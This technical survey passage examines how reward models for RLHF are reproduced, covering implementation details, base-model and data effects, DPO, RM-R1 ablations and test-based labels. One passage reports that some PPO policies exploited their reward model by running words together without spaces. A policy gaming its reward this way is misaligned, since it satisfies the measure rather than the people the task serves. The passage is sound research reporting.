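The 2023 reproduction failed to recover the selective copying that made the original summarisation results interesting. Ziegler and colleagues called their original models "smart copiers". The models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Their summaries began with the first three words of the post in 28% of all cases, but in only 0.2% of cases when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey".

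When Hugging Face trained on summarisation, the reward went up, but the summaries were poor and showed no such copying. The post describes training as brittle and attributes the poor summaries to overfitting, but doesn't identify what caused the overfitting.

This is weak evidence against the original method, because the experiment was so different. The smart copiers had 774 million parameters, and during their training people kept labeling the policy's newest summaries while the program retrained the reward model 19 times. The released code can train only on a fixed set of labels. Ziegler and colleagues had tried a fixed set, also with 60,000 labels, and found that the model often wrote inaccurate summaries. They warn, though, that the gap between the two set-ups could be largely noise, because they couldn't afford to repeat the runs with human labelers.

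It is also unclear whether smart copying was worth reproducing. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were only checking whether the text came from the source, which is quick to do. If so, the behaviour depended on those labelers' habits, and even correct code would not reproduce it without their labels.

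### The 2020 summarisation models

OpenAI tried again the following year with closer supervision of its labelers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained reward models on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The dataset is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label Reddit users put on their own summaries. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors to compare the summaries and later released the comparisons, so others did not have to collect new ones.

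Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used these comparisons to train reward models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. OpenAI's main models had 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The reimplementation used new code, a different base model and the same human labels, though the labels may not match exactly, because Huang and colleagues' training set has 92,858 pairs, while the 2020 paper gives 64,832 for its dataset.

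The two groups also tuned their models differently. For each model size, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between 3 and 10 random seeds, and kept the reward model that did best on held-out data. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.000003, for every model and stage of training. For the smallest model, that rate is a fifth of the one OpenAI chose. They reported the average of four seeds.

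They used AdamW, a variant of Adam, with an epsilon of 0.00001, and their 25 numbered details don't include a correction to match TensorFlow. Their reward models still trained stably, so the correction seems to matter much less for getting a reward model that works than for reproducing OpenAI's old curves.

### Where does an answer end?

A scalar reward model produces a number at every token, but training adjusts only the number at the end token. In an example from Huang and colleagues' 1B model, for a summary that ends "leave me alone?", the numbers at the last five tokens are −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65. Only the last is the score, so code that reads one position too early gets 0.24 instead of 0.65.

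Their program finds the end token by locating the first padding token and going back one position, which only works if padding has its own token. If the end token is also used for padding, the first "padding" token is the end token itself, so the program selects the last word or punctuation mark of the answer instead. Using one token for both purposes also causes errors when people score released models.

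Using the same token for padding and for the end of a summary also causes a problem earlier, when the base model learns to write summaries. Training ignores padding, so it also ignores the end token, and the model never learns to stop. Its summaries then often have no end token for the reward model to score. Huang and colleagues gave every summary without an end token a fixed score of −1, and they suspect that OpenAI did the same.

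The two reproductions describe OpenAI's 2020 code slightly differently. The code reads the score at the position just before the end token according to the 2023 post, but at the end token itself according to the 2024 paper. A reward model can probably learn from either position, but training with one and scoring with the other would cause the kind of error in the example above.

When a post exceeds the 512-token limit, OpenAI's code removes its last paragraph and keeps the "TL;DR:" at the end of the prompt, which tells the model to start summarising. In one example, this shortened a post from 519 tokens to 449. A simple cut at 512 tokens would stop in the middle of a sentence and could remove the "TL;DR:". Someone who rebuilt the dataset that way would train on visibly different prompts, although only for long posts.

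### A disagreement over a square root

The new output layer of a scalar reward model, called the head, starts with small random weights. Stiennon and colleagues report drawing them from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), a bell curve centred on zero, where d is the width of the network. Hugging Face found 1/√(d + 1) in OpenAI's code, as did Huang and colleagues, and both called the paper's version a typo.

OpenAI's 1.3B model has a width of 2,048. The paper's formula then gives 1/2,049, or 0.00049, and the code's gives 1/√2,049, or 0.0221. If both numbers are standard deviations, the weights in the code are 45 times as large.

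The two numbers may not both be standard deviations, however. The second number in this notation is usually the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. A variance of 1/2,049 means a standard deviation of 0.0221, the value the code uses. The 2023 post puts the standard deviation second in its own formulas, so its writers may have read the paper's notation the same way. The paper and the code could well agree, and the "typo" would be a difference in notation.

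A reader who made the wrong choice would still start training with a different reward model. If the values that reach the head are independent and about 1 in size, the first scores have a standard deviation of about 1 with the larger weights and about 0.02 with the smaller ones. With the smaller weights, the model therefore starts with almost no preference between any two answers, and the gradients that the head passes back to the rest of the network start 45 times smaller. Adam mostly cancels a uniform change in gradient size, unless the gradients are so small that epsilon matters, which is where the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam differ. Neither reproduction compares the two starting points, but Stiennon and colleagues found that the random draw for the head affected their results, which is one reason they trained several seeds.

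### How accurate were the rebuilt models?

Preference agreement on held-out TL;DR pairs rose with model size and hardly changed between seeds. The table gives the mean over four seeds, with the standard deviation for the overall figures. A batch here is a group of pairs that OpenAI sent to labelers together.

| Test pairs | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All TL;DR pairs | 0.628 ± 0.002 | 0.669 ± 0.003 | 0.689 ± 0.004 |
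| Batch 11 | 0.508 | 0.603 | 0.653 |
| Batch 13 | 0.771 | 0.708 | 0.745 |
| Batch 17 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| News summaries | 0.627 ± 0.013 | 0.665 ± 0.010 | 0.686 ± 0.003 |

Stiennon and colleagues reported that doubling model size adds about 1.8 percentage points. The rebuilt models gained 6.1 points from 1B to 6.9B parameters, which is about 2.8 doublings, or 2.2 points per doubling. This is the strongest result of the reproduction, because the trend held despite changes in code, base model and learning rate.

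The results include no OpenAI reward model tested on the same pairs, so they don't establish whether the rebuilt models are better or worse than the originals. The closest comparison is on news summaries, which neither group used for training. OpenAI's 1.3B and 6.7B models agreed with labelers 62.4% and 66.5% of the time, against 62.7% and 68.6% for the rebuilt 1B and 6.9B models. These figures are close, but the test pairs may differ.

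OpenAI's practice of keeping the best seed probably matters little here. If its results varied as little across seeds as those of the rebuilt 6.9B model, picking the best of ten would add about 0.6 points. The choice of learning rate could matter more.

Accuracy varies much more between batches than between seeds. The 1B model did no better than chance on batch 11 but got 77% of batch 13 right. On batches 13 and 17, the largest model did worse than the smallest, so a group that tested on only one of those batches would have concluded that size doesn't help. The variation is probably partly because the batches compare different kinds of summaries. The training pairs come from 47 pairings of summary sources, and the validation pairs from 241. Some comparisons are also harder for people. Stiennon and colleagues report agreement rates of about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest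 comparisons, and about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest.

Huang and colleagues also sorted the pairs by the labelers' confidence, and were puzzled that the 6.9B model was right on 79.5% of pairs with a confidence of 1 but only 76.5% of pairs with a confidence of 9. The scale described in the 2020 paper explains this. Labelers used nine points to rate how sure they were that summary A was better than summary B, *or the converse*, so a 1 means strong confidence in one summary, a 9 means strong confidence in the other, and the uncertain answers are in the middle. The results fit this well, since accuracy falls to 58.9% at 4 and rises again from 58.1% at 6. There is no row for 5, which would mean no preference.

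The group also checked the reward models' choices against those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The 2.8B and 6.9B models agreed with it on 72.6% and 76.7% of pairs, but the 1B model agreed on only about 37%. That is odd, because a model that agrees with people 63% of the time would normally agree with another reasonable judge more than half the time. The 35-point increase in agreement from 1B to 2.8B is also out of proportion to the 4-point increase in accuracy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1B model learned different preferences, but a problem in how they set up the comparison could also explain the low figure, so it should be checked before anyone relies on it.

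Runs with different seeds could have almost the same preference accuracy and still produce very different policies. At 1B, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds, but two of the runs produced policies that exploited the reward model by running words together without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9B policy.

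The raw scores varied between seeds too. For the 2.8B reward models, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 for the mean score and 0.3 percentage points for accuracy. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, so each run settled at its own level. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by shifting the scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same. This step changes only the level of the scores, whereas the 2019 code also changed their spread.

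### The reward implicit in DPO

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the reward implied by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is as accurate as that of an ordinary reward model. The DPO reward of an answer is

β × log( probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model )

The DPO models were trained on the same pairs as the ordinary reward models, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. β was set to 0.05 to match the PPO runs. The DPO reward had lower validation accuracy than the ordinary reward model at all three sizes and on all four seeds.

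The group suggests three possible reasons. The ordinary loss applies only at the end token, while DPO's applies to every token. Only DPO's loss contains β. And a scalar reward model can change its score a lot by adjusting the head, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

DPO has a much harder task than an ordinary reward model. To score one summary 1.0 higher than another, an ordinary reward model only has to output two numbers that differ by 1.0. With β at 0.05, DPO has to change the ratio of the two summaries' probabilities by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. A typical pair of summaries has about 60 tokens in total, so if the change is spread evenly, each token in the preferred summary has to become about 1.4 times as likely, and each token in the other less likely by the same factor.

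Huang and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both methods used the same settings, but those settings may not suit both equally well. A learning rate of 0.000003 and a single pass over the data could be enough for the scalar reward model and too little for DPO, though DPO would need a smaller change in probabilities if β were larger. The result does show that the two methods aren't interchangeable. A group that reproduces a scalar reward model but trains it with DPO, with all other settings unchanged, should expect lower accuracy even if its code has no errors.

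## How much of a reported gain comes from the base model, the data or the benchmark?

The effects of the base model, the data and the benchmark depend on each other, so a reported gain can't be divided into fixed shares. But each effect can be as large as the gain that a new method reports. Changing the base model has moved benchmark scores by up to 14 points, and changing the preference data has moved them by almost 10. New methods often come with a new base model and new data, so a group that reproduces a method on an older base model may get a much lower score even if its code is correct and the method works.

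### The same training on 40 base models

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the base model. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters on the same small public dataset, HelpSteer2, and tested them all on RewardBench. For each base model, they searched for the best learning rate and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data.

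The group did this twice, because HelpSteer2 has two kinds of labels for the same answers. One set of models learned from pairwise preferences with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other learned to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity, which the group then combined into one score.

The default in this study is Meta's Llama 3 family, which more than half of the top 30 RewardBench entries used in December 2024. The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best alternative.

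| Size of base model | Default | Trained on pairs: default → best | Trained on ratings: default → best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 billion | Llama-3.2-1B | 55.6 → 69.9 (gemma-2-2b) | 67.8 → 78.6 (Qwen2.5-1.5B) |
| 3 to 6 billion | Llama-3.2-3B | 56.9 → 70.5 (Qwen2.5-3B) | 77.7 → 80.8 (Qwen2.5-3B) |
| Over 6 billion | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 76.1 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 83.2 → 88.1 (gemma-2-9b) |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 14% is described as relative, but it is a difference of 14.3 percentage points, from 55.6 to 69.9. The relative increase is 26%. Another headline figure, a 15.5% gain from starting with a fine-tuned model, is relative, since the score rose 11.3 points, from 72.9 to 84.2. Because the percentages mix two measures, the scores are a more reliable basis for comparing a rebuilt model with this study.

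Some of the 14 points come from size, since gemma-2-2b has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-3.2-1B. Qwen2.5-1.5B is much closer in size and scored 66.6, so a lead of 11 points remains.

The results for pairs also partly reflect training that went badly. Falcon3-10B was the third-best base model with ratings, at 85.9, but scored 57.7 with pairs, the same as Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has about a sixteenth of the parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability when training on pairs. So if a group rebuilds a Bradley-Terry model on a new base model and gets a score in the fifties, it should suspect the training run before the base model.

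The type of label mattered as much as the base model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.7 when trained on pairs and 83.2 when trained on ratings of the same answers. Ratings contain more information than pairs, so the two models differed in more than training method, although Ahrabian and colleagues treat the result as a comparison of methods. A group without these auxiliary ratings can't train a model of the kind that scored 83.2.

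Correcting for a different base model after the fact is difficult. The group tried to predict RewardBench scores from each base model's size and its results on two coding benchmarks, one safety benchmark and one instruction-following benchmark. The average error was about 3.2 points, or 1.7 when the group added estimates of what the pretraining data contained. These predictions are accurate enough to shortlist base models, but not to determine whether a 2-point shortfall comes from the base model or the method.

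### Five models called Llama 3.1 8B

In a paper, "Llama 3.1 8B" could refer to Meta's pretrained model, Meta's chat version, or a version another group trained from it. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, released its Tulu 3 model after each of three training stages: fine-tuning on example answers, DPO on preferences, and reinforcement learning. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from all of these on HelpSteer2 ratings, and Malik and colleagues did the same on a much larger set of preference pairs.

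| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench, trained on ratings | RewardBench 2, trained on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Meta's Instruct version | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 3 after fine-tuning | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |

Both studies found that the pretrained model is the worst starting point, scoring 8 to 11 points below the best, but they ranked the other starting points differently. The fine-tuned Tulu model beat Meta's by 1 point in the first study and lost to it by 4.6 in the second. The later Tulu stages lowered the score in the first study but not in the second. The studies used different labels, data and benchmarks, so it is unclear which of these caused the disagreement. Anyone reproducing a reward model needs the exact name of the checkpoint it started from.

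### What the preference data change

Malik and colleagues also trained each of their base models on different preference data. The Tulu mix has 270,000 pairs, with GPT-4o as the judge. The Skywork mix has 80,000 pairs, which its developers selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that score well on benchmarks. These are the scores on RewardBench 2:

| Base model | Tulu mix | Skywork mix | Both |
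| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B after fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Which base model is better depends on the training data. Llama beats Qwen by about 6 points with either mix alone, but Qwen is slightly ahead when the two mixes are combined. A study that used only the Skywork mix would have found an advantage for Llama that disappears when the other mix is added.

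Dataset size alone doesn't explain the differences in scores between datasets. The Skywork mix beat the Tulu mix with all three base models, although it has less than a third as many pairs. Still, using only part of either mix lowered the scores. Scores for individual skills also changed much more than the averages. For the Tulu base model, switching from the Tulu mix to the Skywork mix raised the score for detecting off-topic answers from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered the score for detecting factual errors from 74.3 to 62.9.

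Each score in the table comes from the best of several training runs, chosen by benchmark score. Someone who reproduces a model with a single training run should expect a slightly lower score. Two of the group's reward models have the same base model, data, learning rate and number of passes, but scored 72.9 and 71.9.

Training settings can matter as much as the base model. With the Tulu base model and the Tulu mix, two passes at a learning rate of 0.000003 gave a score of 63.5, while three passes at 0.00002 gave 49.8. Some of the skill headings in the table of training passes are wrong. For example, the "Factuality" column has values such as 35.6 and 37.5, which the main table lists under instruction following.

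Malik and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by reversing preferences in the training data. The resulting models scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, where guessing would give about 25. The model that scored 6.1 had learned to rate bad answers above good ones. These cases are too extreme to show how much a few per cent of wrong labels would lower a score, but they are a useful warning that a score far below chance usually means the "chosen" and "rejected" columns are swapped.

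A reward model's benchmark score can also depend on which models wrote the answers. The group compared how different reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. Training on the Tulu mix, which contains answers from Tulu models, strengthened the preference for Tulu's answers. If most of the correct answers in a test set came from one model family, a rebuild on a different family could lose points for this reason alone.

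If the original group filtered its dataset, a reproduction needs the filtering steps as well as the dataset's name. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the Skywork mix and kept pairs that a small model, Qwen3-4B, ranked correctly in at most 60% of its attempts. They then balanced the task types and used a second model, Qwen3-Max, to remove pairs whose labels looked unreliable, which left only about 5,700 pairs.

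Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, instead removed pairs where annotators saw only a slight difference, as well as very long texts. This cut HelpSteer3-Preference from over 40,000 pairs to about 21,000. Anyone rebuilding the data would need the annotators' ratings of preference strength to repeat this filter, and the same two models to repeat the previous one. Publishing a list of the pairs left after each filter would solve both problems.

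### False clues and leaked prompts

Public preference data can contain clues to which answer was preferred that have nothing to do with quality. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, found one such clue in about 30% of the Skywork mix, in pairs from a source called magpie_ultra. A special marker that opens a chat turn appeared in every rejected answer in these pairs and in none of the chosen ones. The rejected answers also usually had several turns, while the chosen ones had a single turn.

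A reward model can get all these pairs right by looking for the marker. It will then have excellent accuracy on validation data from the same source, but that accuracy won't measure how well it judges maths and code, the main subjects of these pairs. Chen and colleagues removed the whole source, so anyone who rebuilds the model with the full Skywork mix would be using quite different data.

Overlap between training and test prompts is a separate problem. Skywork's first dataset included pairs whose prompts overlap with RewardBench prompts, and the second version, v0.2, leaves those pairs out. Chen and colleagues mark the RewardBench results of three Skywork models as possibly contaminated.

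Malik and colleagues tested reward models from both Skywork versions on RewardBench 2. Scores fell from 75.8 to 75.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 73.1 to 71.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so retraining on the cleaned data changed the models' general ability by only about a point. Because most prompts in RewardBench 2 are new, these results can't show how much the overlap affected scores on the first RewardBench.

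Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but this drop is not a good measure of contamination, because they also have to beat three wrong answers instead of one. The first 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 92.5 on RewardBench and 19 points lower on RewardBench 2. If it had a 92.5% chance of beating each of three wrong answers, and its errors were independent, it would get 0.925³, or 79%, of prompts right. The format alone could then account for 13 of the 19 points. Errors on the same prompt are probably related, though, which would make this share smaller.

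Malik and colleagues have some evidence that developers tuned their models to the first benchmark, RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks correlate less strongly for other groups' models than for the models Malik's team trained. But most of the other groups' models were chosen because they did well on RewardBench, so their scores cover a narrow range, which lowers the correlation even without any tuning.

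### How much is a higher benchmark score worth?

Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 tend to choose better answers in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

For PPO training, the benchmark score said much less. The group started from the fine-tuned Tulu model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and trained it against 17 reward models. These five show the pattern:

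| Reward model's base and data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N average | Policy after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu, Tulu mix, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, both mixes | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu, Skywork mix only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama Instruct, both mixes | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu, reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first two reward models are 18 points apart on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differ by only 0.2. The Llama reward model has the highest benchmark score and best-of-N result in the table, yet training with it barely improved the policy. In that case, the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, the mismatch described earlier. Performance dropped less when the only mismatch was between the reward model's training prompts and the prompts used in PPO.

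A rebuilt reward model that beats the original on the benchmark because it uses a different base model may therefore train a worse policy. These results cover one policy of 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect could differ for other policies.

### RM-R1, stage by stage

The base model, the data and the training method all contribute to the reported gains of RM-R1, a family of generative reward models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Given a question and two answers, the model first decides whether the question needs reasoning or is ordinary chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and judges the answers against it. In either case, it then chooses answer A or B.

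Chen and colleagues train it in two stages:

1. **Distillation.** The base model, a Qwen 2.5 Instruct model, learns to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, wrote the first versions. About a quarter of them reached the wrong verdict, so the group gave these to OpenAI's o3 together with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a corrected judgement.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model judges about 64,000 further pairs from public datasets. It gets a reward of 1 if its choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

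In the second stage, the model writes seven judgements for each pair, and training compares each judgement's reward (1 if right, −1 if wrong) with the average of the seven. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is 0.43. Each right judgement is then 0.57 above the average and each wrong one is 1.43 below it, so each wrong one gets more weight in the update. (The algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, which doesn't change this ratio.) If all seven agree, every reward equals the average and the pair gives no signal about which verdict to prefer. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs on which the model's judgements still disagree.

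The second stage needs only ordinary pairwise preferences. The machine-written judgements in the first stage are auxiliary data, similar to the human critiques that some other methods use.

The group measured what each part adds on RewardBench, with the 32-billion model:

| Version | RewardBench | Added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model with a judging prompt | 85.8 | |
| With reinforcement learning | 89.5 | 3.7 |
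| With rubrics as well | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| With sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.8 | 0.7 |
| With distillation first (full RM-R1) | 91.4 | 0.6 |

The base model scores 85.8 on RewardBench before any of this training, and reinforcement learning on public labels supplies two-thirds of the gain above that score. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient and that distillation is indispensable, but distillation adds only 0.6 points, or about 18 of the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. Two runs by Malik and colleagues with identical settings differed by more than that, though on another benchmark.

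Distillation looks much more important on two other benchmarks. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content and ignores style, and RMB covers 49 practical situations. The group compared distillation with simple fine-tuning, in which the same base model learns to give the verdict without any reasoning.

| Training of the 32-billion model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
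| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Distillation only, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Full RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

With all the data, RM-R1 beats simple fine-tuning by 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. A group that ran the same code correctly could therefore reasonably report that the reasoning adds almost nothing if it tested only on RewardBench, or that it adds a lot if it tested only on RMB.

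The distillation stage is also the hardest to repeat. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so others can train on the same judgements. But a group that wants to apply the method to new questions has to buy new judgements from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and can do so only while Anthropic and OpenAI still offer those models. Even with the same models, a second run would produce different text.

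Skipping distillation might lower the RewardBench score only slightly, as the version without it scored 90.8. The ablation of the separate parts covers only that benchmark, so the effect on RMB is unknown, but judging from the table, the drop could be several points. Training may also become less stable. When the 14-billion-parameter model was trained without distillation, the reward fell sharply near the end, while the run that began with distillation improved steadily. Someone who reproduced the first run and kept only the last checkpoint might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work.

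Another option is to start from a model that already reasons. The group applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on 800,000 examples, many of them written by its own reasoning model. This approach needs no judgements from Claude or o3. The effect of the base model also depended on its size here. Averaged over the three benchmarks, this approach scored lower than the two-stage recipe at 7 billion parameters (69.2 against 73.9), higher at 14 billion (79.6 against 77.8) and about the same at 32 billion (81.5 against 81.2).

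### Where do the figures for older models come from?

A reported gain also depends on the score given to the older model. Chen and colleagues reran older models when the weights and prompts were public and otherwise copied published figures. Their main table doesn't mark which figures were copied, apart from a note that the DeepSeek-GRM models, DeepSeek's generative reward models, had no public weights. Hu and colleagues are more transparent, putting an asterisk next to every result they produced themselves because the original paper didn't report it.

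Copied figures can look like independent confirmation. *RM-R1*, *CE-RM* and *IRPM* all list a RewardBench score of 86.0 for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, but *RM-R1* took the score from DeepSeek's report, and *CE-RM* also uses a published figure. *CE-RM* uses published scores for RM-R1 on RewardBench and RM-Bench too, and for all its results on J1, another generative reward model, so its table doesn't independently check those scores. It reports its own runs of RM-R1 only on JudgeBench and PPE Correctness.

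CLoud, which writes a critique before giving a numerical score, is one of the few methods here with two versions. Chen and colleagues list it at 82.8 on RewardBench. Hu and colleagues list 82.0 for a version from the DeepSeek-GRM paper, which is built on Gemma-2-27B and uses the same amount of data as DeepSeek-GRM, 237,000 examples. The close scores aren't good evidence that the rebuild was faithful, because a stronger base model could be making up for a weaker implementation.

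Comparing two groups' figures for the same released model is more informative. *CE-RM* and *IRPM* both include the Reward Reasoning Model (RRM), a generative reward model that comes in two sizes and was trained on 420,000 examples. All of Hu and colleagues' figures in this table come from their own runs.

| Model | Benchmark | Hu and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
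| RRM-7B | RM-Bench | 70.8 | 70.4 | −0.4 |
| RRM-7B | JudgeBench | 60.9 | 67.0 | 6.1 |
| RRM-7B | PPE Correctness | 60.1 | 65.4 | 5.3 |
| RRM-32B | RM-Bench | 82.8 | 85.4 | 2.6 |
| RRM-32B | JudgeBench | 75.1 | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| RRM-32B | PPE Correctness | 67.9 | 75.3 | 7.4 |

*IRPM*'s table doesn't show which figures were copied and which came from new runs, so these differences may be between an original score and a re-run or between two re-runs. The same applies to JudgeLRM-7B, a model trained on 100,000 examples, which scores 58.7 on RM-Bench in Hu and colleagues' run and 64.7 in *RM-R1*.

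JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a difference of 6.1 points is about 21 pairs. PPE Correctness has 12,700, so 7.4 points is about 940 pairs, far too many to be rounding errors. The two groups may have scored PPE Correctness differently, since Hu and colleagues describe it as a best-of-N test and Song and colleagues as a set of pairs. The limit on reasoning length could matter too. Chen and colleagues found that their models improved as they raised it from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing, so a re-run with a short limit could cut off a model before it reaches a verdict. The judging prompt is another possible cause.

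Such differences make it risky to combine figures from different papers. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model that started from Qwen Instruct scores 59.3 on PPE Correctness in Hu and colleagues' run. The version that started from DeepSeek's model scores 75.6 in *IRPM*, although the two versions were almost equal on Chen and colleagues' own benchmarks. RRM-32B's score differs by 7.4 points between Hu and colleagues' paper and *IRPM* even though the model is the same, so nearly half of the 16-point gap between the RM-R1 versions might come from the evaluation rather than the base model.

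Hu and colleagues report the lower figure in six of the seven comparisons. Seven comparisons are too few to show a general tendency, and they cover only models that happen to appear in more than one of these three papers, so they can't be used to estimate how often reproductions of generative reward models fail. But a single difference can decide which model looks better. Hu and colleagues' own model, CE-RM-4B, scores 69.7 on PPE Correctness, which is 1.8 points above RRM-32B if RRM-32B's score is 67.9, but 5.6 points below it if the score is 75.3.

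## How do labels from unit tests differ from pairwise preferences?

Unit tests are a source of labels, while pairwise preferences are a format for labels, so the same dataset can involve both. A file of "chosen" and "rejected" programs can come from running tests or from human judges, and you can't tell which from the loss function.

The source is whoever or whatever made the judgement. The form is what the training file records.

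| Source | Recorded as a pair | Recorded for each answer separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person | Which of two answers is better | A rating, such as 4 out of 5 |
| A language model | Which of two answers is better | A rating, or "correct" or "incorrect" |
| The execution of code | Passing program chosen, failing program rejected | Pass or fail, or the pass rate (the share of tests passed) |

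Developers can turn test results into pairs, but they can't recover all the test results from the pairs. If a file records only that program A beat program B, a reader can't tell whether either program works. Both may work, with A easier to read, or both may fail, with A failing fewer tests. If the developers state that every chosen program passed all its tests and every rejected one failed at least one, each pair gives two results. Even then, the file leaves out every program that wasn't paired with another.

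### Eight solutions to one problem

Suppose a language model writes eight solutions to a programming problem, and three pass all the unit tests. This gives eight labels, three passes and five fails. Pairing each passing solution with each failing one gives 3 × 5 = 15 preference pairs, but the pairs contain no more information than the eight labels because they are derived from them.

If all eight solutions to a problem fail, or all eight pass, they yield eight labels but no pairs. A file of pairs therefore leaves out problems that were too hard or too easy for the model.

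This affects hard problems most. If each of eight solutions has a 5% chance of passing, all eight fail about two-thirds of the time. Pairs also change how much each problem counts in training. A problem with one passing solution out of eight gives 7 pairs, and a problem with four gives 16, so a problem of medium difficulty has more than twice the weight of a hard one unless the developer limits the number of pairs per problem. With separate labels, both problems count equally.

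### The level that pairs leave open

Separate labels also provide an absolute level for the scores, which pairs leave undetermined. Suppose a reward model gives a passing and a failing solution 5 and 3 on one problem, and −2 and −4 on another. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.127 for each pair, and training on these pairs does not push the scores for the two problems toward a common level.

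If the function σ turns each score into a probability of passing, the failing solution with a score of 3 gets 95%, and the passing one with a score of −2 gets only 12%. Both probabilities are badly wrong, so training on pass labels would lower the first score and raise the second. Eight failing solutions are useful too, because training on their labels lowers all eight scores.

Best-of-N selection doesn't need the absolute level of the scores, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. The level matters when a user wants to know whether even the best of the N programs is likely to work.

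### Two losses from one starting checkpoint

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two forms directly in *MARTI-MARS²* and got much better results with separate labels. In their system, several language models search together for a solution to a programming problem. The search often ends with several programs that pass the problem's public tests, which the system can see. A reward model then picks the one most likely to pass the private tests, which decide whether the answer counts.

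To get training data, the group had each model in its pool write eight solutions to each problem in DeepCoder, a public collection of programming problems with tests. The private tests gave each solution a label r of 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The group then trained two reward models from the same checkpoint, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose scalar model. One learned from the labels by squared error, the other from pairs of passing and failing solutions by the Bradley-Terry loss:

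squared error = (σ(s) − r)²

Bradley-Terry = −log σ(s_pass − s_fail)

Here s is the score of a solution. The test data were two sets of solutions to 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Language models wrote the first set before the group's reinforcement learning and the second set after it. AUC is the chance that a random passing solution scores higher than a random failing one, so guessing gives 50%. For accuracy, a solution counts as a predicted pass if its score is above the median.

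| Reward model | AUC, first set | AUC, second set | Accuracy, first set | Accuracy, second set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting checkpoint | 71.2 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry on pairs | 67.4 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| Squared error on labels | 78.7 | 79.3 | 69.9 | 71.6 |

Squared error raised AUC by 6 to 8 points, and Bradley-Terry training lowered it by 4 to 6.

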